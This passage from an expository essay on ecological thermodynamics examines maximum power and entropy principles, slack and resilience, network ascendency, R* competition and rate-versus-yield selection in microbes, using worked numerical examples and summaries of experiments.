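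Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, defend Rod Swenson's version, which he also proposed as a fourth law of thermodynamics. In this version, a system takes whichever available path raises entropy fastest at each moment, and need not reach the best final state. They tested it by applying a voltage to silver flakes in alcohol, which made the flakes line up into chains that conducted electricity. In the main experiments, they connected two nearly identical vials in parallel, so that both always had the same voltage, and put a large resistor between them and the power source to limit the current.

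In 14 of the 15 runs that Han and colleagues tabulate, only one vial carried a significant current. A chain that forms in one vial lowers the voltage across both, which leaves too little to build a chain in the other. At 300 volts, the highest setting, both vials conducted and shared the current. They conclude that a dissipative structure outcompetes others by using up the energy gradient they need, and they regard natural selection as one case of this more general process.

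They also avoid the circular reasoning that Lotka's clause about constraints invites, because they chose a circuit whose maximum they could calculate beforehand. For a source of 80 volts and a resistor of 500 kilohms, Ohm's law gives these values:

| Resistance of the vial | Power in the vial | Power in the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 kilohms | 0.1 mW | 0.1 mW |
| 500 kilohms | 3.2 mW | 6.4 mW |
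| 12 kilohms | 0.3 mW | 12.5 mW |

The power in the vial peaks when its resistance equals that of the resistor, the same 50 percent point that Odum and Pinkerton had found. The chains of flakes typically lowered the vial's resistance far below that point. In the final state nearly all the heat came from the resistor, and the current averaged 97.6 percent of the calculated limit. As Han and colleagues emphasize, a principle of maximum entropy production therefore has to specify which system's entropy production it means.

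The experiment clearly shows one structure excluding another, but it is weaker evidence that the most efficient structure wins, because the vials were nominally identical and chance decided which one formed a chain first. To separate efficiency from speed, the team would have to test a chain that forms quickly but conducts poorly against one that forms slowly but conducts well. The high final current is also unsurprising, since any good conductor, such as a copper wire, would bring the circuit close to its limit.

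Han and colleagues also predict that civilizations will use ever more energy. Extending a growth rate of 1.5 percent a year, they calculate that humanity will use as much power as the earth receives from the sun by about 2600, and as much as the sun's entire output by about 4100. They call this rise "not optional or cultural". In 1974, Odum had used Lotka's principle to forecast the opposite, that energy use would soon level off. The forecasts differ because Odum expected the available sources to run out, while Han and colleagues expect civilization to keep reaching new ones. Neither principle can determine which will happen.

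## 1963 to 2009: The case that lasting systems keep slack

Howard Odum allowed for thrift, but only once a system had tapped every energy source within reach. Other ecologists argued that lasting systems keep what amounts to slack even in good times, in the form of capacity, reserves or alternative pathways that current output does not need. If they were right, the systems that survive long competition may run well below their maximum power.

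### From production to protection

The Spanish ecologist Ramón Margalef argued in "On Certain Unifying Principles in Ecology" (1963) that an ecosystem free of strong disturbance matures. Its structure grows more complex, and it needs less energy per unit of living mass. In "The Strategy of Ecosystem Development" (1969), Eugene Odum, Howard's older brother, turned this into a general account of succession, the sequence of changes that follows a fire or the abandonment of a field. Christensen (2014) quotes his description of the endpoint, a stable ecosystem in which "maximum biomass and symbiotic function between organisms are maintained per unit energy flow".

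Eugene Odum listed 24 contrasts between young and mature ecosystems, including these:

| Feature | Young | Mature |
|---|---|---|
| Production per unit of living mass | High | Low |
| Living mass supported per unit of energy flow | Low | High |
| Net production of the whole community | High | Low |
| Nutrient cycles | Open | Closed |
| Stability | Poor | Good |

Eugene Odum concluded that succession leads toward the greatest protection against outside disturbances. Farmers want the greatest production, which requires keeping their fields at an early stage of succession. He thought people needed both young and mature land and warned against covering the continents with cornfields.

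The two brothers' principles conflict less than the table suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field of weeds has 2 units of living mass and takes up 4 units of energy a year, while the forest that replaces it has 100 units of mass and takes up 10. Each unit of mass in the forest uses a twentieth as much energy as in the weeds, which is the trend Margalef described. But the forest as a whole takes up two and a half times as much energy, as Lotka would have expected.

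The main difficulty is deciding whether the energy a forest spends on upkeep counts as useful. In Eugene Odum's mature ecosystem, respiration uses nearly everything photosynthesis makes, so net production is close to zero. If only new growth counts as useful, a mature forest has almost no useful power, and selection for useful power should not lead there. If upkeep counts as well, the forest may have more useful power than the weeds.

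In *Foundations and Frontiers of Ecosystem Science* (2019), Corman, Collins and colleagues reviewed 1,598 papers that cite Eugene Odum's 1969 article. Of these, 458 tested at least one of its 24 predictions. Nearly 60 percent of the test results supported the predictions, 23.7 percent contradicted them, and the rest were ambiguous.

This modestly supports the list as a whole but provides little evidence about protection. Researchers tested the group of predictions that includes stability and nutrient conservation least often relative to how often they mentioned it. Support for the prediction that production and respiration come into balance was mostly high at first and has since declined. Corman and colleagues also found that many authors cited the predictions as established facts, although Eugene Odum had offered them as hypotheses.

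### Stability and resilience

Ecologists usually used "stability" to mean a system's tendency to return to equilibrium. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, argued that this tendency has little to do with whether the system lasts. He kept "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium quickly and with little fluctuation, and used "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among populations.

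Holling pictured a system's state as moving around in a bowl with a slice cut out of its rim. Inside a region he called the domain of attraction, the state always returns to the bottom. If a disturbance carries it out through the gap, it does not come back. Stability depends on the steepness of the bowl near the bottom, and resilience on the size of the region and the height of the gap.

Holling's main examples came from the Great Lakes. Fishers in Lake Michigan caught about six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct there. The immediate cause was probably the sea lamprey, a parasite that had spread after the construction of the Welland Canal. But lampreys were still scarce when the trout collapsed. Holling proposed that decades of heavy fishing had used up the population's resilience, so that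 a small additional loss was enough to cause the collapse.

A standard model of a fish stock shows how this can happen without warning. Suppose a lake can hold 100 units of trout, and a stock of N units adds 0.4·N·(1 − N/100) units a year. The largest sustainable catch is then 10 units a year. Now suppose lampreys arrive and kill 2 percent of the trout each year, while the fishers keep taking the same catch.

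| Yearly catch | Stock before the lampreys | Stock after the lampreys arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Steady at 80 | Settles at 73 |
| 9.6 | Steady at 60 | Falls to 46 in 20 years, and to zero about 24 years later |

Before the lampreys arrive, both fisheries look equally sound, and the more heavily fished one yields 50% more. Its lack of slack becomes visible only when conditions change.

The trout collapsed because of a human policy, so they show what a lack of slack can do but not that selection produces slack. Holling's evidence on that question came from Kenneth Watt's analysis of thirty years of records on every major forest insect in Canada. Populations in extreme climates fluctuated widely but could absorb bad years, while those in milder regions were steadier but less able to survive an unusual year. Holling inferred that the balance between steadiness and the ability to absorb bad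 years reflects the range of random events each population has experienced.

His most striking case is the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat conifers. Between outbreaks the budworm is very rare, and balsam fir crowds out spruce and birch. When a run of dry years coincides with mature stands of fir, the budworm multiplies beyond its predators' control and kills most of the mature fir. Spruce and birch suffer less and regain ground. There had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. The forest's output is very low during an outbreak, but outbreaks keep spruce and birch in the forest and renew the budworm's food supply.

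Inefficiency can help a system persist. In a model that Holling built with a colleague, predators concentrated their attacks on some of the prey. When predators became abundant, many wasted effort on the same few victims, and enough other prey escaped to prevent the violent population swings that would otherwise have driven one species extinct.

Holling borrowed from the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin the idea that evolution is a game in which "the only payoff is to stay in the game". He took this to mean that selection favors flexibility above efficiency or any particular reward. He drew this conclusion too quickly, because selection among individuals favors those that leave more offspring now, and an individual gains nothing if its species is flexible a thousand years later. Holling conceded that his sample of cases was biased, since ecologists had documented few systems for long enough.

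One of his own examples can instead be read as a case of maximizing. A parasite of aphids, brought from Europe to Australia, changed its fecundity there, where fewer aphids arrive from elsewhere to replace those it kills. If a model by Neil Gilbert and R. D. Hughes is right, the parasite's breeding rate in each country let it use its aphids as heavily as possible without wiping them out.

### Ascendency and overhead

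Resilience in Holling's sense is hard to measure, because an ecologist would have to know the full range of conditions from which a system can recover. The American ecologist Robert Ulanowicz looked for slack in something easier to observe, the network of flows by which energy or matter passes from one species to another. *Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009) gives the formulas.

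Let T_ij be the flow from i to j, T_i everything that leaves i, T_j everything that enters j, and T the sum of all the flows in the network. The capacity of the network is

C = −Σ T_ij·log₂(T_ij/T)

It is large when the total flow is large and when it divides among many links. Part of this capacity is ascendency, which measures how far the flow follows definite pathways:

A = Σ T_ij·log₂(T_ij·T/(T_i·T_j))

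The rest is overhead, which the 2009 paper calls reserve:

Φ = −Σ T_ij·log₂(T_ij²/(T_i·T_j))

Ascendency, A, is how much we learn about a unit's destination by knowing where it came from, multiplied by the number of units. A and Φ always add up to the capacity, C = A + Φ. The logarithms are to base 2, so they count bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question.

If two sources send out 50 units each and two sinks receive 50 units each, the total flow is 100 units however the sources divide their output between the sinks.

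| How each source divides its 50 units | Ascendency | Overhead | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 to a sink of its own | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 45 to one sink, 5 to the other | 53 | 94 | 147 |
| 25 to each sink | 0 | 200 | 200 |

In the top row, the source determines the destination, which gives one bit of information for each of the 100 units. In the bottom row, neither the source nor the destination gives any information about the other. That leaves two bits of uncertainty per unit, for an overhead of 200.

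A principle that ranks systems by energy flux would rank these networks equally. But if one sink fails, one source in the first network has no outlet, while both sources in the other two are still linked to the remaining sink.

That link helps only if the surviving sink can take more than it already does. Overhead is calculated from present flows, without their upper limits, so a network whose links are all full gets the same score as one with the same flows and room to spare. It measures alternative pathways, which are one kind of slack, but not unused capacity.

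Ulanowicz and colleagues apply the formulas to part of the food web in the cypress swamps of southern Florida. Carbon passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes, and the route through the fish loses the least carbon. They compare the observed network with two hypothetical ones. In the first, the fish have displaced the turtles and snakes. In the second, a disaster has removed the fish, and the turtles and snakes have partly taken their place. The flows are in milligrams of carbon per square meter per year.

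| Network | Total flow | Ascendency | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 102.6 | 53.9 | 121.3 |
| Fish only | 121.8 | 100.3 | 0 |
| Turtles and snakes after the loss of the fish | 99.7 | 44.5 | 68.2 |

The total counts the same carbon twice, once when a fish eats a prawn and again when an alligator eats the fish. By this measure, streamlining raises the flow by 19 percent, so a rule of maximum flow would favor it. But if a virus kills the fish, the fish-only network stops entirely, while the network with three routes loses 3 percent of its flow. The 3 percent depends on an assumption about how far turtles and snakes would make up for the missing fish, which nobody tested by removing the fish.

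Ulanowicz at first expected ecosystems to gain ascendency steadily as they developed, driven by feedback loops of the kind Howard Odum relied on. By 2009 he and his colleagues held that a system needs both ascendency and overhead. With too little ascendency it is too weak and disorganized to survive, and with too little overhead it collapses at the first unfamiliar disturbance.

To say where the best balance lies, they divide ascendency by capacity, call the result a, and calculate

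F = −e·a^β·ln(a^β)

The measure F is zero at both extremes and reaches 1 at a = e^(−1/β). With β = 1, the peak is at 37 percent ascendency, close to the middle row of the table with two sources. They compare an earlier proposal, the product of ascendency and overhead, to Odum and Pinkerton's treatment of power, and object that the best balance need not fall at exactly one half. They therefore don't fix β in advance but estimate it from data.

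If the peak is fitted to ecosystems that exist today, it shows only where those ecosystems lie. Showing that ecosystems away from the peak perish would require records of some that did. F can also rise when part of the network is lost. In the swamp example with β = 1, F is 0.986 for the full network and 0.997 after the fish have gone, so the loss of the fish counts as a slight improvement unless one also considers the drop in total flow.

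*Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks* applied the approach to six trade networks, including those for oil, iron and steel, and the water used to make traded goods. By this measure, the networks could apparently become more efficient without becoming less robust. So even if slack protects a system, the system can have more than it needs.

It is also unclear how selection would maintain overhead. The turtles in the swamp eat prawns because they can live on them. They gain nothing from being a substitute for the fish, and the alternative route they provide for the alligators is a by-product.

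### Growth in good and bad years

One argument for slack applies to ordinary inherited types whenever the environment fluctuates, and it needs no selection among ecosystems. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A boom type doubles in a good year and shrinks to 0.3 of its numbers in a bad one. A steady type grows by a factor of 1.3 in a good year and shrinks to 0.9 of its numbers in a bad one.

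The boom type has the higher average growth factor, 1.15 against 1.10. But growth compounds, so the yearly factors have to be multiplied. One good and one bad year together multiply the boom type by 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the steady type by 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. The square root of each product is the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would have the same effect. It is 0.77 for the boom type, which therefore dies out, and 1.08 for the steady type, which grows by about 8 percent a year.

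The average of the logarithms of the yearly growth factors replaces the constant r in the simple formula for selection. That average is −0.26 for the boom type and 0.08 for the steady type. After ten good and ten bad years, in any order, the steady type has multiplied almost fivefold, while the boom type has shrunk to 0.6 percent of its original number.

This works only if a bad year strikes all the members of a type at once. If each animal had good or bad luck independently of the others, the luck would average out across a large population, and the boom type would grow by 15 percent every year and displace the steady type. Slack protects a type against droughts and hard winters because they hit every animal together.

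In 1966, the Israeli biologist Dan Cohen applied this reasoning to annual desert plants that leave some of their seeds dormant in the soil. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, a seed that germinates produces four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and every dormant seed survives.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Factor in a wet year | Factor in a dry year | Average | Geometric mean |
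|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| One third | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plants that germinate every seed capture the most light in a wet year and have the highest average growth, but the first dry year wipes them out. The type that prevails keeps two thirds of its seeds dormant, although all of them could have grown in a wet year.

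### Spare capacity in the body

Slack inside a single animal is easier to measure. A structure's safety factor is the load it can bear divided by the load engineers expect. For an elevator cable it is around ten. In the 1990s the American physiologist Jared Diamond and colleagues calculated safety factors for animals' organs. They measured how fast a mouse's small intestine could absorb nutrients such as glucose and compared this with the rate at which its food supplied them. The capacity was very roughly twice the load.

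An intestine uses energy even when it is idle, so spare capacity lowers an animal's power on an ordinary day, but it can still raise r. Suppose that upkeep for a safety factor of k lowers r by 0.02·k a year, and that overloads lower it by a further exp(−2k). With no margin (k = 1), the total loss is 0.155. The loss is lowest, at 0.056, when k is 2.3, and rises to 0.080 at k = 4 because the added upkeep lowers r by more than the prevented overloads would have. Selection for r would therefore leave the animal with more capacity than it normally uses, but not enough to make it completely safe.

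The figures do not prove that the surplus evolved as insurance. A safety factor depends on what counts as the normal load. A mouse nursing a large litter eats more than twice as much as usual, so some of the capacity that looks spare one month may be in use the next. The intestine also grows when a mouse has to eat more. A physiologist would need to know the heaviest loads wild mice meet, and how often they meet them, to separate insurance from ordinary use.

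### What the system maximizes, and over what period

Defenders of maximum power can accommodate much of this. Droughts and overloads could count as constraints in Lotka's clause, provided that someone lists them before seeing which types survive. Fat and dormant seeds also fit Howard Odum's idea that some parts of a system specialize in storage. Alternative pathways do not fit it, because the reserve that Ulanowicz and colleagues measure is, as they point out, not a stock of anything.

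Odum's other answer was that natural systems pulse. In "Nature's Pulsing Paradigm" (1995), he, his brother Eugene and Eugene's son William proposed that these systems typically alternate between slow accumulation and short bursts of consumption instead of settling into a steady state. Howard Odum thought that pulsing could yield more power in the long run than a steady state. On this view, the budworm forest does not sacrifice power by building up fir for decades and consuming it in a few years.

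The linear machine of 1955 shows when pulsing can increase useful power. At the best load, useful power grows with the square of the force, and a steady force of 10 gives 25 units. A force that alternates between 15 and 5 gives 56.25 and 6.25, an average of 31.25, which is a quarter more. To get this gain, the machine must readjust its load at each change, and it uses a quarter more energy. If the energy supply is fixed, pulsing gains nothing in this model.

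Hall and McWhirter cite a network analysis in which Brian Fath and colleagues compared principles based on energy, emergy, exergy and dissipation and judged them consistent with one another. The principles may agree on the general direction in which ecosystems develop, but the quantities are not interchangeable, as the three networks that each carry 100 units show.

Some of the dispute is only about the time scale. In the trout lake, the fleet that takes 9.6 units a year has the larger total catch for the first 66 years after the lampreys arrive, though it catches nothing in the last 22 of those years. After that, the fleet that takes 6.4 units a year stays ahead. Over a century, maximizing the total catch therefore means keeping a margin, as Holling advised. The same is true of stored reserves, which lower output now and raise it later.

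Using a longer period does not settle which quantity selection maximizes. Averaged over all possible histories of 20 years, the boom type multiplies sixteenfold and the steady type less than sevenfold. If each animal uses the same amount of energy, the boom type has the higher expected energy flux, and its lead grows as the period gets longer. But the boom type's average is that high only because of a few histories with very many good years. The boom type finishes ahead of the steady type only if at least 15 of the 20 years are good, which happens about 2 percent of the time.

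So selection in a fluctuating environment favors the type with the highest average logarithm of growth, not the type with the greatest expected power over one year or a thousand. The steady type and the desert plant with its idle seeds are still maximizers, because they maximize that average.

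## 1980 to 2026: Models of competition for a shared resource

The steady type and the desert plant succeed because of their own growth factors, which their rivals do not affect. When types share a resource, the growth of each also depends on how much of it the others leave. Models of this competition calculate which type wins without assuming that any quantity is maximized. A reader can then check whether the winner also has the greatest energy flux, useful power or efficiency.

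### The species that can live on the least

Around 1980 the American ecologist David Tilman and others modeled competition among several species for one scarce resource. Each species has a break-even level of the resource, written R*, at which its growth just balances its losses. When the resource is above that level, the species grows in number and draws the resource down, and when it is below, the species declines. The species with the lowest R* can therefore keep growing until too little is left for any of the others.

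The simplest setting is a chemostat, a culture vessel into which fresh medium flows at a constant rate while the same volume, cells included, flows out. Suppose the flow replaces a fraction D = 0.1 of the contents every hour, and the fresh medium carries S = 10 units of sugar per liter. At a sugar level R, a species grows at the rate

μ·R/(K + R)

where μ is its maximum growth rate and K, the half-saturation level, is the sugar level at which it grows half that fast. Growth balances the outflow when

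R* = K·D/(μ − D)

Two invented species show how this works:

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum growth rate, per hour | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Half-saturation level | 1 | 5 |
| R* | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Yield, biomass per unit of sugar | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sugar uptake when alone, per liter per hour | 0.975 | 0.944 |
| Biomass when alone, per liter | 1.95 | 4.72 |

If B has the vessel to itself, the sugar settles at 0.56. A few cells of A added at that level grow at 0.18 per hour and lose 0.1 per hour to the outflow, so they multiply. The sugar then falls below the level B needs, and B washes out. B cannot return, because at a sugar level of 0.25 it grows at only 0.05 per hour.

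When A wins, sugar uptake rises by 3 percent and living mass falls by 59 percent. Sugar leaves this vessel only through the cells or the outflow, so uptake is D·(S − R*), and the species with the lowest R* always has the highest uptake. Lotka's claim about energy flux therefore holds here, but Odum's claim about useful power fails if the useful product is new biomass, because production falls from 0.47 to 0.20 units per liter per hour.

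Competition in the vessel does not select for waste as such. If the flow replaces 40 percent of the contents every hour, R* is 4.0 for A and 3.3 for B, so B wins, and the vessel holds more living mass than A could maintain there. In both cases, the yield has no effect on the outcome separate from the growth rate. At the slower flow, where A eventually wins, B still takes an early lead if a few cells of each are put in fresh medium, because B grows faster whenever the sugar level is above 3. Growth rates in an empty environment therefore do not predict the winner at that flow, just as they did not in Chevin's simulation.

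### Tests with algae and grassland plants

Huisman, Jonker and colleagues (1999) tested a version of the rule for light in *Competition for light between phytoplankton species*. Microscopic algae shade one another, so less light passes through the water as their numbers grow. In theory, each species growing alone dims the light at the far side of the vessel to its own critical intensity, and the species with the lowest critical intensity displaces the rest.

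They used two green algae, *Chlorella* and *Scenedesmus*, and two cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria). They first grew each species alone in a flat vessel 5 centimeters thick, lit from one side at 60 micromoles of photons per square meter per second. They measured the light leaving the other side and also estimated the critical intensity by fitting the model to the whole course of growth. Then they grew the species together.

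| Species | Critical intensity, measured | Critical intensity, fitted | Species it displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlorella* | 2.75 | 1.80 | All three others |
| *Microcystis* | 2.85 | 2.30 | *Aphanizomenon*, *Scenedesmus* |
| *Aphanizomenon* | 2.44 | 2.64 | *Scenedesmus* |
| *Scenedesmus* | 6.49 | 5.71 | None |

The fitted values predict the winner of all six pairings, but the measured values predict the wrong winner in two, because *Aphanizomenon* let the least light through but lost to *Chlorella* and *Microcystis*. Huisman and colleagues suggest that the two sets of values differ because the species absorb different colors of light. The test is still strong because the team made its predictions from species growing alone and also predicted the time course of nearly every contest.

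The winners captured more light when the difference between the species was large. After correction for light absorbed by the medium, *Chlorella* grown alone captured about 13 percent more light than *Scenedesmus* grown alone. But when *Chlorella* displaced *Aphanizomenon*, the amount of light captured hardly changed.

To measure a land plant's R* for nitrogen, an ecologist can grow the species in its own plot, wait for its mass to stabilize and measure the nitrogen left in the soil. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Plant and Microbial Controls over R\* for Nitrogen* (2014), R* has correctly predicted the outcome of competition in California grasslands, alpine meadows and Midwestern prairies.

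### Plants that recycle and gather nutrients

In the chemostat, sugar is both the scarce resource and the source of energy. A plant gets its energy from light but may run short of nitrogen, so the species with the lowest R* for nitrogen need not capture the most energy.

When nutrients are recycled, the species that wins the competition can differ from the one that captures the most energy. Suppose a plot keeps all 100 units of its nitrogen because whatever the plants shed returns to the soil. One species leaves 5 units in the soil, holds 95 and sheds a tenth of them each year, so it takes up 9.5 units a year. Another leaves 15 units, holds 85 and sheds 30 percent, so it takes up 25.5. If each unit of nitrogen supports the same amount of photosynthesis, the second species fixes 2.7 times as much energy, but the first wins because it leaves less nitrogen in the soil. Rivals share the benefit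 of the second species' faster recycling, as they do with the faster circulation that Lotka described.

Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, compared lowest R\* and highest energy intake as criteria for predicting which trees win, using a model in which trees divide their energy among leaves, roots and wood. Trees with different divisions competed for nutrients and light at various rates of nutrient supply. The division that put the most energy into roots gave the lowest R\*, a different division gave the highest energy intake, and the winning trees used neither.

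The example of tall and short wheat suggests why. A tree that puts everything it can into roots may lose the competition for light, while dividing growth in the way that gives a stand the highest intake may leave too little for a trunk that can grow above a taller neighbor. The result comes from one model, and Ju and DeAngelis proposed field studies to check it. But it means ecologists can't assume that when one of the two simple criteria fails, the other must be right.

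In *Nutrient fluxes at the landscape level and the R\* rule* (2010), Ju and DeAngelis modeled plants that gather nutrients from outside the plot at a rate proportional to their mass. When the plants gathered enough, the most productive species, which were roughly the best competitors, maximized the local nutrient level instead of minimizing it.

A simple balance shows how the rule can turn around. Suppose 10 units of nutrient reach a plot each year from other sources. The soil loses half of its stock each year, and the plants lose 0.1 units for each unit of their mass. At a steady state, gains equal losses, which gives the following levels in the soil:

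| Mass of plants | Soil nutrient without gathering | Soil nutrient if plants gather 0.2 units per unit of mass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 80 | 4 | 36 |

The species with more mass leaves less of the nutrient in the soil, as the R* rule requires, unless plants gather nutrients from outside the plot, in which case it leaves more. Competition can then raise production on the plot, much as Odum expected from his feedback loops, because the plants that grow best also bring in more nutrients. But those nutrients come from elsewhere, so a gain on the plot does not show that production has risen across the whole landscape.

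### Fast cells and thrifty cells

Many cells can extract energy from sugar in two ways. Respiration produces about 30 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose and fermentation about 2, but fermentation can run much faster. If a respiring cell uses one molecule of glucose in the time a fermenting cell uses 20, the fermenting cell makes 40 molecules of ATP to the respiring cell's 30. If the ATP supply limits growth, the fermenting cell grows faster, although it uses 20 times as much sugar.

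Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, treated this as a dilemma. Cells that share a supply of sugar do better if all of them are thrifty, but a fast, wasteful cell does better still because it takes sugar the others would have used. In one of their simulations, a steady supply of the resource supports a population that makes ten cells from each unit. Then a few cells appear that make only one cell per unit. The wasteful type excludes the other as long as it gains energy faster. If both types die at the same rate, the population then falls to a tenth of its former size while using the same amount of the resource.

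Fast cells may be wasteful because they save protein, rather than because of the trade-off that Odum and Pinkerton described. According to *Public goods and metabolic strategies* (Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2016), when sugar is plentiful, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs more protein to get energy at a given rate by respiration than by fermentation. A cell that ferments can use the saved protein for growth.

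Biologists who assumed that cells maximize yield have often predicted their chemistry wrongly. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (2015) gives the example of fast-growing yeast, which ferments some of its glucose to alcohol although respiring all of it would provide far more ATP. It considers maximum rate the better description of cells in ordinary cultures. That conclusion depends on how biologists usually grow cells, as the review by Bachmann and colleagues makes clear:

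| Method | Who can use the sugar | What selection favors |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a sample to fresh medium while the cells are still growing fast | Every cell in the flask | Fast growth |
| Chemostat | Every cell in the vessel | Growth at low sugar levels |
| Tiny droplets of medium in oil, each with one founding cell | The founder's descendants | Many offspring per unit of sugar |

Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, developed the droplet method with *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that ferments sugar. They let single cells multiply in separate droplets, then broke the droplets, mixed all the cells and distributed them among droplets again. A cell that uses sugar efficiently leaves more descendants in its droplet, so its type makes up more of the next mixture. A fast-growing cell gains nothing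 by using up its sugar early, because it can't reach the sugar in other droplets. Over many rounds, the method selected strains with higher yield. These strains grew more slowly, and the mutations behind this trade-off changed how the cells take up glucose.

McCully, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, competed two strains of the same species in flasks and in droplets. The fast strain turns glucose into lactic acid and gets 2 molecules of ATP from each glucose molecule. The slow strain lacks the enzyme for that reaction, makes other products and gets 3. The starting mixture was about 80 percent slow strain. In flasks, the team moved 1 percent of the culture to fresh medium every 48 hours, and the slow strain fell below 0.003 percent after two transfers. In droplets, it had reached 99.33 percent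 by the fourth transfer.

This is clear evidence that access to the sugar decides which strain wins, since species, medium and starting mixture were the same. The size of the effect in the droplets is harder to explain. If cell numbers followed ATP, the ratio of the slow strain to the fast one would grow by a factor of 1.5 per round, and the slow strain's share would rise from 80 to about 97 percent in five rounds. Its share rose further than that, so something besides ATP yield probably helped it.

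Separation does not favor slow growth in itself, because rate and yield conflict only among types that can't combine fast growth with high yield. In another of the team's experiments, *E. coli* grew with three other strains and came to dominate both the flasks and the droplets because it had the fastest growth and the highest yield.

The outcome also depends on what determines success in each round of selection. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, grew *E. coli* repeatedly in millions of droplets and expected it to stop wasting sugar by releasing part of it as acetate, as it does when it grows fast. The evolved bacteria released as much acetate as before but produced more cells in the later phase, when they consumed it. Rivals in other droplets could not take the acetate, so releasing it wasted less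 than it would in a shared flask. Because each type's share of the next round depended on its number of cells rather than their mass, a type could also gain by dividing into smaller cells.

Microbes that produce a resource can outcompete those that don't without keeping all of it. *How public can public goods be* (2022) models producers that keep part of the resource they make, while the rest becomes available to non-producers. The R* rule still determines the winner. Producers win if the part they keep benefits them more than production harms them, and otherwise non-producers displace them.

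Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that the high yield of respiration helped single cells evolve into multicellular organisms. Related cells that stay together keep other cells away from their food, as the wall of a droplet does, so selection favors using the food efficiently.

### Competitors as heat engines

Pfeiffer's model does not include the laws of thermodynamics, so it allows efficiencies above 100 percent. Babajanyan, Koonin and Allahverdyan (2022), in *Thermodynamic selection*, included those laws by treating competing organisms as heat engines that draw on the same hot body. Each engine's efficiency cannot exceed the limit of 1 − Tc/Th. Its power follows the same curve as in the linear case of 1955, with a peak at half of that limit.

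The model leaves out upkeep and internal losses, lets the engines affect each other only through the shared source, and does not specify how they use the work they extract. Organisms run on chemical differences instead of heat, but Babajanyan and colleagues argue that the mathematics is the same near equilibrium.

In their first case, the source never runs out but delivers heat at a limited rate, as the sun does to a patch of ground. Let x be an engine's efficiency as a fraction of the maximum possible. In suitable units, the engine draws 1 − x of heat and produces x·(1 − x) of power. Two equal engines at maximum power would each draw 0.5 units. If the source supplies only 0.6, at least one engine must run at an x above 0.5.

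| How the engines share 0.6 units | Efficiencies, as fractions of the limit | Power of each | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first takes all it can use | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.25 and 0.09 | 0.34 |
| They share equally | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.21 and 0.21 | 0.42 |

If the supply were 0.5 or less, the second engine would get nothing. Babajanyan and colleagues compare the second engine to a plant invading an established stand. In their model, such a plant has to be more efficient than the residents and does better with a larger leaf area, which they say agrees with observations of invasive plants.

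This supports Lotka's view that a limited supply favors organisms that use it economically, but only if newcomers can't take what the residents already use, the way tall wheat takes light from short wheat.

In the second case, the hot body cools as the engines use it, and the engines are compared by the total work each has stored by the end. An engine with a fixed efficiency has to stop when the body has cooled until the limit equals that efficiency. If the hot body starts at twice the temperature of the cold one, in kelvins, the limit starts at 50 percent, and an engine with sole use of the hot body stores the most work at an efficiency of 29 percent.

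A rival changes this. Babajanyan and colleagues let each engine in turn adopt its best reply to the other, and the efficiencies ended up cycling between 15 and 18 percent. Their equations give the following amounts of stored work, where 100 is what each engine stores if both use the efficiency that would be best for one alone:

| Efficiency of first engine | Efficiency of second engine | First stores | Second stores |
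|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 29% | 100 | 100 |
| 16% | 29% | 120 | 58 |
| 16% | 16% | 76 | 76 |

This resembles the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where each side gains by a choice that leaves both worse off. The engines also go past the point of maximum power. At the start, power is highest at an efficiency of 25 percent, so an engine at 16 percent is both less efficient and less powerful than one at 25 percent. It gains because it takes heat that its rival would have used.

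Babajanyan and colleagues get a result closer to Odum's principle when engines adjust their efficiency as the source cools, keeping it at the same fraction of the current limit. When two such engines compete, the one whose fraction is nearer to one half stores more energy. An adjustable engine at one half also beats any engine with a fixed efficiency. The model leaves out most of the energy needed for adjusting, and including it would reduce this advantage.

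### How many share the source

An engine that stores more than its rival has not necessarily stored as much as it could. For two adjustable engines, the formula in *Thermodynamic selection* gives these shares of all the work that the source could yield:

| Fractions of the limit | First stores | Second stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 25% | 25% |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 30% | 27% |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | 33% | 33% |

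When an engine at one half competes with one at two thirds, the engine at one half stores more, 30 percent compared with 27. But against either rival, an engine at two thirds stores more than an engine at one half would. It stores 27 instead of 25 percent against a rival at one half, and 33 instead of 30 percent against a rival at two thirds.

Selection can therefore favor either type. If the two engines share the only source, and the one that stores more leaves more descendants, the engine at one half takes over. If there are many separate sources, each with two engines paired at random, and all their descendants mix before the next round, the type at two thirds spreads because it stores more on average.

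The same formula extends to n engines on each source. With many sources and random mixing, the fraction that no other type can beat is

n/(2n − 1)

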